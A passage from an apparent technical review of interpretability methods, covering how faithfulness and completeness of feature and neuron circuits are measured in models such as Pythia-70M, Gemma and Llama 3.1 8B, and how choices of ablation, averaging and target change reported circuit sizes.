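Accuracy has two definitions. An answer may count as correct if the correct verb scores above the incorrect one, or only if it scores above every other token in the vocabulary, as Li and Subramani require. If a circuit preserves the gap between "is" and "are" but raises "was" above both, its answer is correct only under the first definition. The baseline is about 50 per cent under the first definition and usually near 0 under the second.

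Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to every possible next token $t$:

$$D(C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}.$$

The divergence is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so to score well, a circuit must reproduce the model's predictions about all other words as well as its choice of verb form. This may require more features.

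### Scores above 1

Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the logit difference in favor of the right answer is larger for the circuit than for the full model. If some features add 6 to this difference and others subtract 2, the full model's total is 4. With a baseline of 0, a circuit that keeps only the helpful features has a faithfulness of 6/4, or 1.5.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found a more extreme case in Pythia-70M using garden path sentences, whose openings suggest one structure but may turn out to have another. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. A circuit of 65 SAE features for such sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48, while a circuit of 155 features for openings like "The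 guitarist knew the song" had a faithfulness of only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably lacks many features that favour the garden path reading, in which the politician signed the bill. When they lowered the selection threshold to admit more features, the score approached 1, slowly and with reversals.

Whether a faithfulness score of 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the goal. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two goals. If the goal is to find the components that help a model do a task, a higher score is better. If the goal is to find every component that affects the task, including those that favour the wrong answer, 1.5 is as far from the model's behaviour as 0.5.

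### How the ablation method changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested how much a score depends on the details of the experiment by keeping a circuit fixed and varying the method. Their main case was the circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found for sentences about Mary and John. Its published score was 87 per cent, which is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted.

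| Choice | Original method | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Attention heads | Connections between components | Substantially higher |
| Replacement value | Mean | Value from another prompt | Lower |
| Token positions | Specific positions | Every position | Lower |
| Prompts used for the mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average, then divide | Divide, then average | Substantially higher |

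Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated exactly the connections outside that set, the median score was well over 100 per cent. With the method held fixed, scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

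Miller and colleagues also argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. If the connection's value is instead replaced with its value from another input, the position information stays the same and the circuit can omit the connection. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit using values from other inputs but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, so their three search algorithms seemed to miss part of it. When the search used the same ablation as the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered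 the circuit perfectly.

Later studies have repeated some of their experiments with a second ablation method. Arora and colleagues mostly used mean ablation. With zero ablation, which they tried only on circuits found without contrastive pairs, they again found that activations inside the MLP gave the smallest circuits and that RelP outperformed integrated gradients. Li and Subramani used zero ablation and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. These results suggest that comparisons between methods can hold when the ablation method changes, even if individual scores do not. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how results depend on the intervention by testing fixed sets of attention heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

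*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation as a practical compromise. In early experiments, it was much harder to get circuits to pass one part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples activations, than a mean-ablation test. Critics object that mean values may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The paper replies that such a state should lower a circuit's performance much more often than raise it, so the score is unlikely to overstate how well the circuit performs. That argument is weaker for the logit difference, which can rise because an ablation lowers the wrong answer's logit.

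The largest recent discrepancy in measured performance comes from how connections are treated. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections. Marks and colleagues also ablate only nodes when they compute faithfulness. All connections between the remaining features keep working, so their score tests the choice of features but not the connections drawn between them.

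### Averaging and intact layers

Marks and colleagues average the performance measure over all examples before dividing, as do Arora and colleagues. Hanna and Mueller compute a ratio for each example and then average the ratios. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, does the same. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0, and the baseline is 0. Averaging first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. The denominator is small when the full model barely prefers one answer to the other, so a few such sentences can dominate the average of the ratios.

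Researchers often leave the early layers intact as well. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness from layer 2 of Pythia-70M onwards, counting from 0. Features in the early layers mostly detect particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit, so a feature for "teacher" would not help on a sentence about an athlete. Hanna and Mueller tested their circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them, but word detectors needed for only one sentence still tended to fall below the selection threshold. They therefore left the embeddings and layer 0 intact in Pythia-70M, and layers 0 to 2 in Gemma-2-2B.

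Such a score measures how well the selected features work when the model can already recognize every word, and the features that recognize the words do not count toward the circuit's size. The baseline should leave the same layers intact. Otherwise, even an empty circuit may score above 0. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers of MLP neurons intact when it tests a circuit, but its baseline ablates every head and neuron. With the numbers above, if the intact parts alone raised the logit difference from 0.2 to 1.7, a circuit with no neurons would have a faithfulness of 1.5/3.8, or 39 per cent.

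### What counts as one feature

In template sentences, a feature counts separately at each token position, but in ordinary text it counts only once. Ten features that each matter at five positions therefore make 50 nodes in a template and ten in ordinary text. Summing a feature's effects over positions, as Marks and colleagues do for ordinary text, can also change which features pass the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, a feature with an effect of 0.06 at each of two positions fails at both, but its summed effect of 0.12 passes.

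The count also depends on how many places in the model have an SAE, because a concept carried along the residual stream needs a feature at each SAE on the way. Marks and colleagues use 18 SAEs and the Gemma project uses four, so a hundred nodes in one circuit do not represent the same amount of information as a hundred in the other.

Error terms cause a further mismatch. Each one in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as a single node, so including it can raise a circuit's score with little increase in measured size. Marks and colleagues therefore report faithfulness both with and without error nodes. Arora and colleagues include an error term in an SAE circuit if its attribution score exceeds the threshold. For circuits of larger components, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses a weighted edge count that accounts for how many of a component's neurons belong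 to the circuit.

Even with these conventions fixed, the number of features depends on the dictionary. A narrow dictionary might have one feature for plural nouns, while a wider one might have separate features for plural people and plural objects. Researchers call this feature splitting. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), if a dictionary has fewer features than the layer has concepts, some concepts are missing or share a feature, while if it has more, some features never activate or duplicate others.

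Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found distinct features with nearly identical directions. This redundancy was greater among the features that contributed most to the total activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, although the dictionaries had 4,000 to 128,000 features.

Duplicate features can make a circuit larger or remove a concept from it. Suppose a plural feature has an effect of 0.16, and a wider dictionary divides its activation equally between two copies. Each copy has an effect of 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 drops both. If the researcher keeps a fixed number of top features, the two copies may take two places. Splitting a feature into narrower ones changes the circuit in a similar way, because each narrower feature matters on fewer sentences.

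However, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B and found no significant difference in circuit size on the four agreement tasks. Splitting and duplication are still reasons to report dictionary width, but a wider dictionary does not always give a larger circuit.

### The faithfulness target

Researchers reduce a curve of scores to a single circuit size by choosing a target score and finding the smallest circuit that reaches it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, for example, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 per cent of the performance difference. But the choice of target can determine which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit.

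*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 small. Both started from the same published model and were trained further on the same text, but one, the robust version, also trained on inputs with small perturbations designed to cause errors. Both versions correctly completed more than 99 per cent of sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuits consist of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, not of SAE features. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 possible edges with EAP-IG.

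| Faithfulness target | Edges needed, standard model | Edges needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs fewer edges at the 70 per cent target, the two models tie at 80 and 85 per cent, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90 and 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the standard model's circuit contains about half of all the edges. The robust model's advantage at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in three other robust models and after training on a different text collection.

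Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so two models that tie first reached the target at the same tested size but may need different numbers of edges. The robust model's score rose from below 70 per cent at 512 edges to at least 90 per cent at 1,000, and the table doesn't show where in that range it passed each target. The standard model's curve is nearly flat above 85 per cent, so a change of a few points in faithfulness, which a different ablation could easily produce, might change the apparent circuit size by a factor of four.

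Elimadi also counted SAE features, using one SAE per model at the input to block 8. It took 276 features to account for 90 per cent of the total attribution in the robust model and 343 in the standard model. These counts come from adding up estimated effects, not from running the model with only those features, so they are not circuit sizes at 90 per cent faithfulness.

Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a target by combining the scores at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, their two measures are

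$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better, even when they outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size match the full model, and it treats deviations above and below a score of 1 equally. Mueller and colleagues approximate both metrics using ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges.

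Because $k$ runs on a linear scale, half the range of each integral covers circuits with more than half the edges, and only a hundredth covers circuits with up to 1 per cent. The performance of a circuit with a hundred features out of several hundred thousand would therefore hardly affect either measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies another problem with CMD. A method that correctly finds components with strong negative effects gets a worse CMD than one that overlooks them, because including them in its circuits lowers faithfulness.

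The area under the faithfulness curve can also rank models differently from the number of edges needed to reach a high faithfulness target. In Elimadi's results, the area was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, but the standard model needed eight times as many edges to reach 95 per cent faithfulness.

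## Experiments that keep only the circuit

Researchers who ablate everything outside a circuit usually do so at many circuit sizes. This gives a curve of faithfulness against size, from which they quote one or two points.

### Agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues measured these curves for the four subject-verb agreement tasks. They varied the selection threshold to get circuits of different sizes and tested each circuit on sentence pairs they had not used to find it. They set each node outside the circuit to its average value at the same token position. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes retained most of the full model's performance, averaged over the four tasks. With neurons in place of features, retaining half of the full model's performance took about 1,500 nodes. Neurons here are the coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream.

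The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, used a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. A feature circuit of about 500 nodes kept most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 50,000 neurons to keep half. Feature circuits were therefore about 100 times smaller than neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 15 times smaller in Pythia-70M. All these feature circuits could include error nodes, and removing those nodes lowers their scores.

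The increase from 100 to 500 nodes does not necessarily mean that the larger model uses more features to represent grammatical number. Pythia-70M has 18 SAEs and Gemma-2-2B has 78, three per layer, so both circuits contain about six nodes per SAE, although the nodes are not spread evenly over the layers. In the neuron circuits, the number of neurons per location increased much more, from about 80 to about 640.

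### The 86-node circuit

Explaining a circuit in words requires inspecting every node, so Marks and colleagues chose smaller circuits for their detailed analysis. They set the threshold so that faithfulness was just above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, with a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models.

A circuit with this score could still rank the right verb above the wrong one in every sentence, but by a much smaller margin than the full model. Most of the full model's margin comes from nodes outside the circuit. These nodes could be more detectors of the subject's number, similar to those already found, or part of a different mechanism.

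A circuit of 100 nodes can retain most of the performance while one of 86 retains only a fifth, because the larger figure is an average over four sentence structures and the 86-node circuit is for one of them. If that structure still scored 0.21 at 100 nodes, the other three would need to average about 0.6 for the overall average to reach one half. The 86 nodes also include features of the embeddings and the first layers, which the test leaves intact, so it covers fewer than 86 nodes.

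The two small circuits are still informative about how the models work. The one in Gemma-2-2B contains the same kinds of number and clause detectors as the one in Pythia-70M, plus what Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. These features respond to whether the main noun in a phrase is singular or plural, and they stay active on every token until the phrase ends. This description of the features can be correct even though the faithfulness score limits how much of the model's behaviour it can explain.

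### Four dictionaries in Gemma 9B

The circuits in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* are much smaller. The researchers used four residual-stream SAEs, chose features with learned masks, and left out error nodes. One of their circuits reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features across all four SAEs. The agreement circuit they tested for completeness had 55 features.

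Part of the reduction comes from having only four SAEs, because the circuit does not have to include the intermediate steps between them. The masks seem to matter less for agreement, where integrated gradients gave similar results, than for a task in which the model has to predict the output of Python code. The code stores people's ages in a dictionary and then looks up one name. If the name is in the dictionary, the model should predict the age, and if not, it should predict "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. Circuits chosen by integrated gradients never recovered more than half the performance on this task. Even with masks, the task required more features than the others.

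The researchers used the dictionary circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The circuit relies on features that detect repeated tokens. These are a good way to tell whether a name has appeared before, but they respond to any repeated token, even one that is not a key in the dictionary. The researchers therefore swapped the keys and values, so that the code stored names under ages. Looking up "Ethan" should then cause an error, because Ethan is now a value. The model gave 66 per cent probability to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age, and only 8 per cent to "Traceback". This is a single published example, but the test used the intact model, so ablation cannot have caused the mistake.

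### Why names need more features than grammatical number

The Gemma researchers also tested indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They expected their method to do badly, and it needed many more features than they could easily analyse. Many of the circuit's features corresponded to individual names.

The name task needs more features than agreement because the circuit must preserve which name is the answer at every SAE. Suppose the prompts use 20 names and the model has one feature for each name. The circuit then needs at least 20 features at each of the four SAEs, or 80 in total. For agreement, one feature for singular subjects and one for plural subjects would be enough at each SAE, or eight in total. If a name can appear in two positions in the sentence, an SAE near the start of the model needs a separate node for each position,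 which raises the count further.

A circuit of attention heads does not grow in this way, because a head performs an operation on whatever information it receives. The same head can copy "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another, so the 26 heads found in GPT-2 small work for all the names. But a feature represents one particular piece of information, so a task whose answer can be any of many words needs a larger circuit of features than a task that depends on a few distinctions, even if the operation is equally simple.

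### In-context learning in Gemma-1 2B

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should predict "slow". In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for feature circuits behind this ability in Gemma-1 2B, an earlier Google model with 18 layers. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and the attention outputs. For the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input.

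They also redefined a node as a feature together with a type of token, such as the arrows or the words that follow them, so a feature that matters on every arrow in the prompt counts only once. They measured performance on every word pair after the first, because scoring only the last pair gave too much weight to features that copy from earlier in the prompt.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6 on prompts they had not used to select the nodes. Their search and ablations covered only layers 10 to 17, counting from 0. When they ablated only layers 11 and 12, circuits of 10 to 60 nodes were enough to reach the same score.

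That is an 8- to 50-fold reduction, although the number of layers fell only fourfold. To see how this could happen, suppose each ablated layer passes on a fixed share of the performance, and the shares multiply. To retain 0.6 of the performance, each layer must pass on about 77 per cent if there are two layers and about 94 per cent if there are eight. Raising the share from 77 to 94 per cent may take many extra features, because the strongest features are already in the circuit and each new one adds less.

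Kharlapenko and colleagues also used zero ablation. This tends to require larger circuits, because the circuit must then include features active on every prompt, such as those that respond to the prompt's format.

### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model from Meta. For each task, they used 300 sentence pairs to find the circuits and 40 others to test them, and they replaced each activation outside the circuit with its mean value. They compared neurons with features from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs that are eight times as wide as the model's activations. An SAE circuit could include any error term that scored high enough.

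With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs, but SAE circuits were somewhat smaller still. With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons were nearly perfectly faithful on average, and neurons were about as efficient as SAE features.

The 200 neurons cannot be compared directly with the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, because Marks and colleagues ablated attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream together. In the Llama experiment, the candidate nodes were MLP neurons, so attention was left intact. Attention moves the subject's number to the verb in a sentence with a relative clause, and the neuron circuit does not need to include that step. Comparing the neurons with SAEs trained on MLP outputs is fairer, because those circuits also leave attention intact.

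### Whether small circuits need SAE features

The result for Llama removes one argument for SAEs. Researchers could previously cite the 50,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B as evidence that a concept is spread over far too many neurons to study. Arora and colleagues showed that much of the difference between neurons and SAE features came from which neurons were chosen and how they were scored. They reached the same conclusion with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

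Besides having no error terms, a neuron circuit requires no extra dictionaries, which is another reason to prefer neurons. SAE features can also fail to activate on some examples of a concept, so they are not always easier to interpret than neurons.

The remaining argument for SAEs is that their features are easier to understand than neurons, and a small circuit is only useful for explanation if people can understand its parts. Marks and colleagues had people rate interpretability out of 100. For agreement across a relative clause, the selected features averaged 62 and the selected neurons 30. For a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, the features averaged 82 and the neurons 36.

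The researchers trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to predict profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, inspected each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 62 to 88 per cent. They planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. When they instead used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 76 per cent.

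However, these neurons were coordinates of the MLP's output, whereas Arora and colleagues recommend the neurons inside the MLP, which may be easier to interpret. They studied questions that require Llama to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small sets of inner neurons for individual steps, such as the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons. This is evidence that sets of inner neurons can be meaningful, but it does not show that each neuron can be interpreted on its own. A direct comparison would have people rate the inner neurons and the SAE features for interpretability, using equally faithful circuits from the same model.

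### Circuits in image models

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues compared features and neurons in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three such models and averaged each feature's activation over the patches.

To find a circuit, the method starts at the last layer and selects the $k$ features with the largest effect on the score for the correct class. In the layer before, it selects the $k$ features with the largest effect on those already selected, and so on back to the first layer. This makes the circuit less likely to include a feature but omit all the later features through which it acts. The method also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

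The results cover 1,500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against $k$, with any faithfulness above 1 counted as 1.

| Units | Gradients | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Ordinary | 26% | 27% | 30% |
| Neurons | Corrected | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| SAE features | Ordinary | 74% | 64% | 52% |
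| SAE features | Corrected | 94% | 85% | 82% |

Features scored higher than neurons in all three models. Better gradients also raised scores, more than doubling the neuron score in ViT. This agrees with the Llama finding that a poor scoring method can make neuron circuits look larger than they need to be. But the image study used coordinates of the residual stream as its neurons, so it did not test the neurons inside the MLPs either.

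The area under the curve is an average over circuit sizes, and it measures the logit of the correct class relative to the average logit, not the share of images classified correctly. We therefore cannot use a score of 94 per cent to work out how many features a model needs to keep a given accuracy. Each circuit is also specific to one image, so it can be smaller than a circuit that has to work for a whole class.

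One example, with three features per layer, shows how ViT recognizes a Granny Smith apple. Features for the colour green dominate in layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9. For other kinds of apple, the same method would probably select some of the same shape features but different colour features.

### Inserting features into another run

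A related experiment takes selected features from a run where the model shows a behaviour and inserts them into a run where it does not. If the behaviour appears, the features are enough to cause it in that setting. The rest of the model stays intact, so this is a weaker test of sufficiency than ablating everything outside the circuit.

Kharlapenko and colleagues did this with task vectors. A task vector is the average residual-stream activation at the arrows in many prompts for the same task. Adding the vector for antonyms to a run on "fast →" makes "slow" more likely, even though the prompt contains no examples. The researchers wanted to know which SAE features produce this effect.

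Passing the task vector through the SAE gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstructed vector had a weaker effect. A likely reason is that the SAE learned from individual activations, while a task vector is an average of many. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ directly to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|_1.$$

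The first term is the negative log-probability of the correct answers when the model runs with the reconstructed vector. The second is the same kind of sparsity penalty that SAE training uses. In Gemma-1 2B, this method removed about 70 per cent of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect. In tests across several models and SAEs, it removed 50 to 80 per cent.

Some of the remaining features had a large effect on their own. Most of these improved performance on one task and had little effect on unrelated tasks, although translation features often helped with several language pairs. In the few-shot prompts, about 90 per cent of their total activation was on the arrows, where the model is about to produce an answer.

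These experiments need far fewer features than the 500-node circuits because the inserted features only have to indicate which task to perform. The later layers still contain all of the model's information about antonyms. The experiments that kept only the circuit also had to retain the features that use this information to find the answer.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein used insertion to study chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt encourages a model to reason step by step. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B up to 1,000 school-level maths problems, either alone or after three worked examples. They recorded SAE features at the last token in layer 2 and ranked them by how much their activations differed between the two prompts. They then inserted the top $K$ features from the run with worked examples into the run without examples, with $K$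 from 1 to 256.

In Pythia-2.8B, with the wider of two dictionaries, inserting two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2, and larger values of $K$ added little. If the logarithms are natural, the probability rose about 25-fold. The correct answer could still be unlikely, so this increase does not show how many more problems the model would solve. In Pythia-70M, inserting features did not reliably raise the probability of the correct answer and often lowered it.

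In Pythia-2.8B, however, randomly chosen features often worked better than the same number of top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possible explanation is that the ranking measures how much a feature changes, not how much that change affects the answer. Attribution patching multiplies the change by a gradient to estimate this effect.

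The comparison also has problems. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each type of prompt, so the feature at a given index in one dictionary may not correspond to the feature at that index in the other. The prompts differ in more than reasoning, since the worked examples also show the model how to format an answer. The inserted features could carry information about formatting rather than about how to solve the problem.

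In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one SAE for both runs, which lets them identify the features the runs share. They then ablate those features instead of inserting them. They argue that insertion shows only that features can steer an answer, while ablation tests whether the model's direct answer depends on them.

### Why circuit sizes differ between tasks

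The table lists language model results from experiments in which researchers kept the circuit and ablated the rest. It leaves out image models because their scores are averages over many sizes.

| Model | Task | Units kept | Faithfulness | Ablation | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Agreement, four tasks | About 100 nodes | Above 0.5 | Mean | Included |
| Pythia-70M | Agreement, four tasks | About 1,500 neurons | 0.5 | Mean | None |
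| Pythia-70M | Agreement across a relative clause | 86 nodes | 0.21 | Mean | Included |
| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement, four tasks | About 500 nodes | Above 0.5 | Mean | Included |
| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement, four tasks | About 50,000 neurons | 0.5 | Mean | None |
| Gemma-2-2B | Agreement across a relative clause | 223 nodes | 0.21 | Mean | Included |
| Gemma 9B | Smallest circuit reported | Fewer than 20 features | 0.95 | Mean | Excluded |
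| Gemma-1 2B | In-context learning, layers 10–17 | 500 nodes | 0.6 | Zero | Not specified in the main text |
| Gemma-1 2B | In-context learning, layers 11–12 | 10–60 nodes | 0.6 | Zero | Not specified in the main text |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement, four tasks | About 200 MLP neurons | Near 1 | Mean | None |

Some of the variation comes from the tasks. Agreement depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the score compares only two verb forms. In-context learning requires the model to identify the task, apply it to a new word and give the answer a high probability among all the words in its vocabulary. A circuit for in-context learning must therefore preserve more information than one that only has to keep "is" more probable than "are".

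The number of features a circuit needs also depends on how varied the test sentences are. If every sentence in the agreement data used the word "teacher", a single feature for "teachers" could signal that the subject is plural. With many different nouns, the circuit needs either a general feature for plural subjects or a separate feature for each noun. Marks et al. and Kharlapenko et al. avoid some of these extra features by leaving out the early layers, where many of the word-specific features are.

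The results for agreement show that restricting the search to four points in the model, leaving attention intact or changing the scoring method can alter the size of a circuit as much as changing the task. To measure the effect of the task alone, researchers would have to compare several tasks in the same model, with the same SAEs, ablation and target faithfulness. The Gemma 9B project comes closest to this comparison because it used one set of SAEs for agreement, code and names. Those tasks required clearly different numbers of features.

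## Experiments that remove the circuit

A circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour even when the rest of the model could produce it too. In the earlier example min(1, a + b), a circuit with only one of the two features is perfectly faithful but incomplete. An experiment that keeps only the circuit cannot detect the missing feature, because it ablates that feature along with everything else. To find out what the rest of the model can do, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact.

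The two scores are more informative together than apart. If every node adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other nodes do, then

$$F(C) + F(M \setminus C) = 1.$$

A sum above 1 suggests that the circuit and its complement can each produce some of the same part of the output. A sum below 1 suggests that part of the output depends on both. For example, if the output is the product $ab$, with $a = b = 1$, a circuit that contains only $a$ scores 0, and so does its complement. The complement's score can also fall below 0, which happens when the circuit contains the features that favour the right verb and the remaining features favour the wrong one.

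### Removing agreement features

Marks and colleagues ran the complement test on Pythia-70M with the held-out agreement sentences they had used to measure faithfulness. They found that ablating only a few features ended the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

The result held even with every error term left in place. A single error term could easily carry one distinction, such as singular versus plural. If the error terms had carried enough of it, the model would have kept choosing the right verb after the features were removed. The experiment does not show that the error terms are irrelevant, since the model may need them as well as the features.

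Removing a few features ends the behaviour, but keeping most of it takes about 100 nodes. This is probably because agreement depends on a sequence of steps, from detecting the subject's number to promoting the matching verb. Ablating the features at one step cuts off all the later ones, whereas a circuit that works by itself needs every step. A removal experiment therefore measures the number of features in the step with the fewest, which can be far smaller than the number the concept needs.

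*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports a similar asymmetry in the Python dictionary task. Circuits chosen by integrated gradients recovered at most half of the performance, but removing circuits chosen by either integrated gradients or learned masks could bring performance close to 0. In some cases, removing the integrated gradients circuit brought performance slightly closer to 0 than removing the learned mask circuit did. A circuit can therefore have a good completeness score and still explain only half of the behaviour.

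Researchers can remove the connections between features, called edges, as well as the features themselves. Yin and colleagues did both when they studied how GPT-2 small processes CoLA, a collection of about 10,700 sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. When they ablated features, their regression circuits were as faithful and complete as circuits found by attribution. They then ablated edges and found that a small subset, with the features they connect, largely determined the prediction.

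### Random subsets of a 55-node circuit

Ablating the whole circuit can miss a backup feature if the circuit also contains something indispensable. Suppose the output is

$$y = c \cdot \min(1,\, a + b),$$

with all three features equal to 1, and the circuit contains $a$ and $c$. Keeping only the circuit gives the full output of 1. Removing it gives 0, because nothing works without $c$. Both scores are perfect, although the circuit omits $b$. But if only $a$ is ablated, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the full model's stays at 1, because the full model still has $b$.

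Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of completeness that can catch such cases. For any subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit should have the same effect as removing it from the full model:

$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(M \setminus K).$$

The Gemma researchers ran this test on their 55-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause to check whether the intact model uses the features their mask selected.

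The researchers drew five random subsets of 14 nodes each, mean-ablated each subset in both the circuit and the full model, and plotted the two logit differences against each other. The points should lie on the diagonal if the model depends only on the circuit's features. If the model ignores those features or has substitutes for them, its logit difference should fall less than the circuit's. Many of the points were close to the diagonal. When the researchers ablated all 55 nodes, the full model's logit difference fell to 0, so it no longer preferred either verb form.

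This is good evidence that the mask found features the model uses, but five subsets leave a lot untested. Each subset contains about a quarter of the circuit, so each node has a 23 per cent chance of appearing in none of them. On average, about 13 of the 55 nodes would be ablated only in the test that removed the whole circuit. The tests would miss a backup for one of those nodes. Searching for the subset with the largest mismatch would be a harder test than drawing subsets at random.

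The ablation values may also be inaccurate. A reader who reused the project's code reported that it calculated the running averages incorrectly, dividing by the number of batches instead of the number of examples. In the reader's simulations, the resulting error averaged 0 but varied more than ordinary sampling error would. The reader did not know how much this affected the logit differences.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

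Marks and colleagues removed features to edit the profession classifier described earlier, which had been trained only on male professors and female nurses. In their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person decides which features should not matter for the task and ablates them.

For each of the circuit's 67 features, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They removed 55 features in total by setting them to zero.

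The classifier's test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answers are correct when scored against gender instead of profession, so 50 per cent is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
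| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword similarities only | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

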